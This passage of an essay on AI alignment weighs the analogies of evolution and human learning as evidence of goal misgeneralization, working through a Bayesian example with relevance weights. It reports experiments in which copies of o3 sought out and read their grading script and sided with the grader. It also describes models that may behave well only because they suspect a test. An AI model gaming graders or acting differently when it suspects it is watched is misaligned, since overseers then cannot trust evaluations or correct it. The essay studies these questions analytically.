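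Saying that the model had acquired a good character would overstate the result. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on many alignment tests and found that a model that did well on one test was only slightly more likely to do well on another. The average correlation was 0.107, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order. That is higher than chance would produce, but so weak that a model could easily be honest in one respect and deceptive in another.

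Reward-seeking could also explain some of the improvement, because a model that learned what graders like would do well on many tests of good behaviour. The result on impossible coding tasks is some evidence against this, because a model that aimed only to pass the coding tests should have cheated. But a model might refuse to cheat because it guessed that the task was a test of honesty.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the work with open models and their own data. They got the main results with one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and much weaker results with others. They suspect that their conversations weren't good enough to improve the other models, or that newer models had less room for improvement.

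The idea for the OpenAI experiment came from earlier experiments on AI and required no knowledge of evolution or human learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues reasoned that if emergent misalignment occurs, its opposite should too. They tested this prediction and largely confirmed it.

### Has direct evidence made the analogies unnecessary?

In *The evolution argument sucks*, published in January 2026, the pseudonymous writer peralice thinks the comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but that researchers now have much better evidence about how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations. peralice compares this to estimating war casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, and someone who knows nothing else about the next war can reasonably expect the same of it. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine this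 way, because even poor evidence about that war is a better guide than the average of all wars.

A single analogy makes little difference to an estimate once there are even a few relevant experiments. Five of the nine arithmetic models with useful hints ended up following the hints. The estimation rule that gave a 2/3 chance of failure after one failed trial puts the chance that a tenth model would do so at 6/11, or about 55%. If we generously count human evolution as another failed trial of the same kind, the estimate rises to 7/12, or about 58%. If we count childhood as a success instead, it falls to 50%.

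peralice accepts a weak form of the evolution argument, which is that a process that selects by some standard *can* produce a creature with goals other than meeting that standard. The strong form is that AI training probably will produce such goals, or that evolution shows how badly it will go. peralice thinks evolution can't support this, because a genome of reasonable size couldn't make every person want such an abstract goal in every environment. If evolution had no way to succeed, its failure is very weak evidence about developers, who train the network itself.

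Experiments have now demonstrated the weak form directly. In CoinRun and the arithmetic models, training produced the wrong goal even though researchers chose the reward and knew exactly what it was. The human case is much harder to interpret. peralice argues that natural selection favours the spread of inherited traits, not of DNA molecules, so parents who want children like themselves want roughly what selection favours. A commenter replied that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation, though the commenter would probably call an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal misaligned.

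The experimental evidence on the strong form is mixed. The late copy of o3 sided with its grader, Olmo 3 showed no such tendency, and the effects of a small amount of training in good behaviour spread widely in OpenAI's model. These results support neither a general rule that alignment fails in new situations nor a general expectation that it holds.

Another commenter defended the pessimists by separating their argument from the example of evolution. On this view, they are arguing that people can't tell from a good training score how a system achieved it, so nobody can confidently predict how the system will behave elsewhere without studying it further. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this, perhaps the best known. This is a fair defence, but making it means conceding that the argument doesn't need the analogy.

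peralice also rejects the idea that evolution is still useful for explaining the danger to the public. If the comparison doesn't support the strong conclusion, it will only make people feel that they understand AI when they don't. A friend asked peralice for a better analogy, and peralice had none to offer. Analogies have misled peralice before. In 2015 it seemed likely that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have easily observed goals, as animals do, but chatbots then held intelligent conversations with little sign of any. That lesson has become less clear as developers train models to act on their own. Some copies of o3 from the capabilities run searched for the script that would grade them and read it.

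A pessimist can reply that today's systems don't represent much more capable ones. Doomimir argues this in *The Standard Analogy*, where he denies that the ease of getting current AI to do what people want has any bearing on artificial general intelligence. The war example supports him. Experiments on o3 are direct evidence about o3, but they can inform us about an AI that nobody has built only by analogy, just as past wars inform us about the next one. Peralice accepts that past wars are a reasonable guide to the next war.

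Experiments on current AI systems are usually a much closer analogy to future AI than human evolution or human learning is. Future systems will probably have more in common with o3 than with early humans or toddlers. Doomimir's reason for setting aside current models also applies to human evolution, unless he can name something that advanced AI will share with evolving humans but not with today's models. His best candidate is a large rise in general intelligence, which our ancestors went through and no single AI experiment can reproduce.

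Researchers can at least observe smaller rises, and the trends are mixed. o3 became more responsive to its grader as its training continued, but Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits improved from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. Both trends can be real, because Jagadeesh and colleagues tested released models, while the copies of o3 that sided with the grader had no safety training. Willingness to accept correction, the trait developers would need most if the others failed, remained one of the weaker ones.

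Direct evidence may also become less reliable as models become more capable. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and wrote the code the user's way. Someone who saw only the code would have thought the model was loyal to the user. Reward-seeking is most dangerous where no grader is present or where developers can no longer correct the model, and a model that suspects a test will not behave as it would in those situations.

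## Weighing the two analogies consistently: a worked example

Experiments on current AI systems are usually better evidence than either analogy, but someone forecasting a far more capable AI may still want to give the analogies some weight. Giving one more weight than the other isn't a double standard if a relevant difference between them explains the gap. A numerical example makes it easier to see which gaps can be explained this way. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger.

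### Odds, factors and weights

Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that a future AI will show goal misgeneralization serious enough to do great harm. This starting probability must not be based on either analogy, or the same evidence will be counted twice.

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 30% gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an article about weighing evidence in court, gives the rule for updating them:

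$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds}$$

As before, the likelihood ratio is above 1 when the evidence favours the hypothesis and below 1 when it counts against it. Suppose that evolution, if it were fully relevant to AI training, would multiply the odds by 4, and that human learning would multiply them by 1/3. Since neither is fully relevant, each factor gets a relevance weight between 0 and 1, which serves as an exponent:

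$$\text{new odds} = \frac{3}{7} \times 4^{\,w_E} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{w_H}$$

A weight of 1 leaves a factor unchanged. A weight of 0 turns it into 1, so the evidence makes no difference, and a weight of 0.5 takes its square root, so evolution's 4 becomes 2. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back into a probability.

Statisticians use the same device, called a power prior, to borrow evidence from earlier studies. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed it in 2000 for a single set of old data, and *hdbayes* (2025), which describes a statistical software package, extends it to several sets with a separate weight for each. For a long time nobody had a simple formula for the best weight. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives one:

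$$w^* = \frac{d}{2ND + d}$$

Here $N$ is the number of old observations, $d$ is the number of unknown quantities in the statistical model, and $D$ measures how much the old and new cases differ. Suppose a drug cures 50% of patients in the population of an old trial and 60% in the population a doctor now treats. Then $D$ is about 0.02, and an old trial of 1,000 patients should get a weight of about 0.024, so it counts as much as roughly 24 new patients. An old trial of a million patients would still count as much as fewer than 25 new patients.

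This weakens Pope's appeal to the billions of human examples. If childhood differs from AI training in ways that affect the outcome, more children can't make up for the difference. Reznik also finds that giving full weight to a large, badly mismatched study is worse than ignoring it, but that it is useful when discounted correctly. Using twice the best weight does little harm, so a rough estimate of the mismatch is enough.

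We can't get weights for the two analogies from the formula, because nobody can measure $D$ between a childhood and a training run. We have to choose them by judgement, so we should check how much the choice matters.

### Four sets of weights

| Weight on evolution | Weight on human learning | Combined factor | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.333 = 0.333 | 0.143 | 12.5% |
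| 1 | 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1.714 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.577 = 1.155 | 0.495 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.320 × 0.517 = 0.683 | 0.293 | 23% |

For the last row, $4^{0.2}$ is about 1.320 and $(1/3)^{0.6}$ is about 0.517. Their product is 0.683, which reduces the odds from 0.429 to 0.293. This is a probability of 0.293/1.293, or about 23%.

Two people who agree on the starting point and both factors can therefore end up at 12.5% and 63% just by ignoring different analogies.

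### Which weights can someone defend?

An optimist has to give evolution a weight of 0 and human learning a weight of 1 to justify the 12.5%. Pope's rule in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* would justify the 0, because it discounts an analogy whose outcome depended on causes that AI development lacks. But children's decency probably depends on inborn social drives, which AI development also lacks. Someone who applies the rule to both analogies therefore can't keep human learning at 1, so justifying these weights requires applying an objection to only one analogy.

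The 63% figure has the same fault in reverse. A pessimist can reach it by discounting human kindness as an accident of our history while treating our indifference to genetic fitness as a general law. Soares's point that kindness is a narrow target is a fair reason to give human success less weight, but not zero weight. It also doesn't justify raising evolution's weight to 1, since AI developers don't have to work through genes.

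Equal weights of 0.5 also need a defence, even if they look fair. Human learning has the advantage of acting directly on the network that holds a person's values, and someone who chooses equal weights has to say what cancels that advantage. AI's lack of human social drives might cancel it, if those drives are the main reason people are decent.

The weights of 0.2 and 0.6 are easier to defend. Evolution deserves a low weight because natural selection acts indirectly and cannot correct a child. Human learning deserves more because it acts directly, but not full weight, because babies have no concept of their reward circuitry and AIs lack the drives that children inherit.

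How much it should lose is debatable. People born blind develop ordinary human values without ever experiencing the rewards that depend on sight. An optimist can cite this as evidence that values don't depend on the exact details of the reward circuitry. But blind children still have voices, touch and company to trigger their social drives, so this is little evidence about a learner that has no such drives.

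If that doubt halves the weight on human learning to 0.3, the probability rises from 23% to 29%, almost back to where it started. Removing evolution while keeping human learning at 0.6 lowers the probability from 23% to 18%. In this example, then, the argument over inborn drives matters about as much to an optimist's case as the argument over evolution.

### If human learning points the other way

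The factor of 1/3 depends on counting childhood as a success. This is reasonable if success means that most adults are decent. But if success means that the learner comes to want what its training rewarded, most people fail, as Pope's example of the reward button shows.

Suppose that human learning therefore multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 1/3. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6,

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 4^{0.2} \times 2^{0.6} = \frac{6}{7}$$

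and the probability is 46%. An optimist who gives evolution no weight and human learning full weight also gets 46%. No weight between 0 and 1 can turn a factor above 1 into one below it, so dismissing evolution no longer produces a reassuring answer. Before arguing about weights, people need to agree on whether the evidence is good news or bad.

They also need to judge both processes by the same standard. If the standard is decency, evolution did fairly well too, since it produced the same decent people. The table's original factors of 4 and 1/3 come from judging childhood by decency but evolution by a stricter standard, whether people want what selection favoured. Using different standards is legitimate only if someone can explain why each is relevant to what the developers of this AI intend.

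### Counting the same people twice

A deeper problem is that the formula multiplies likelihood ratios, which is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake of wrongly assuming independence with the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died suddenly. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or home conditions that contribute to one death can also contribute to the next. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

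The evolution and human-learning analogies aren't independent either, because they concern the same species and the same values. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says that evolution "built a teacher inside the same brain", meaning the circuitry that steers learning. Whatever a child learns from reward therefore depends on circuitry that natural selection made.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that genes could more easily connect taste buds to an existing reward system than connect the same rewards to a concept like nutrition. A pessimist who cites the resulting craving for junk food as evidence from both evolution and human learning is counting one fact twice.

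The correct calculation, for evolutionary evidence $E$, evidence from human learning $L$ and the hypothesis $G$ of serious goal misgeneralization, is

$$\frac{P(E, L \mid G)}{P(E, L \mid \text{not } G)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(L \mid E, G)}{P(L \mid E, \text{not } G)}$$

The last ratio measures only what human learning adds for someone who already knows about evolution. Suppose the separate factors are 4 and 2, both at full weight. Multiplying them gives a combined factor of 8 and a probability of 77%. But if both rest entirely on the same fact, that people want things other than what shaped them, the last ratio is 1, the combined factor is 4, and the probability is 63%.

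*Honey authenticity*, an article about how laboratories should report tests on honey, suggests the cautious rule of counting only one of several strongly related findings. This works when the findings point the same way, but the factors of 4 for evolution and 1/3 for human learning conflict. Counting only evolution gives 63% and counting only human learning gives 12.5%, so the rule brings back the original problem of choosing which analogy to count.

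It is better to list facts than analogies, and to count each fact once. People's indifference to genetic fitness belongs under evolution, and their refusal to press the reward button belongs under human learning. The decency of most adults is harder to place. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes attributes it mostly to evolution. If he is right, an optimist who counts it under human learning and gives evolution zero weight is still relying on something evolution produced. Nobody has a complete description of human reward circuitry. If we had one, evolution would add no further evidence and the overlap would disappear.

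### A checking procedure

Most people who argue about these analogies never write down a number, and they can check themselves for a double standard without one.

1. Name the conclusion. "AI training can go wrong" needs much less support than "AI training will probably go wrong". The kind of AI matters too. Byrnes asks Pope and Belrose to say openly that their essay won't apply if the most powerful future AIs learn in a very different way from today's language models. He adds that they could say so without conceding that those AIs would be hard to control.

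2. List the objections, and connect each one to the outcome. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this as an example of very weak support. Reid had found real likenesses, but not ones that do much to explain why the Earth has life. A list of differences can have the same defect.

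3. Swap the analogies. Take each objection to evolution and rewrite it for childhood. The objection about missing concepts is still true of babies, so it counts on both sides. The objection about working only through genes is false of the brain's learning, so it counts against evolution alone. Pessimists should do the same with their objections to childhood.

4. Demand a reason for each unequal weight. Courts do this with precedents. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, which the customer had no chance to inspect. A later court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The courts treated the lift and the crane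 differently for a reason that came from the original case.

5. Look for the usual mistakes. One is to treat a contrast as a likeness, for example by answering Pope and Belrose's point about parents' crude tools with a reminder that a chatbot is not a child. Another is to discount twice, by shrinking evolution's factor because its failure was predictable and then cutting its weight for the same reason. People also confuse "more informative" with "informative". If Pope's old weights are cut to a tenth, to 0.06 for human learning and 0.004 for evolution, the two together move the estimate only from 30% to 29%.
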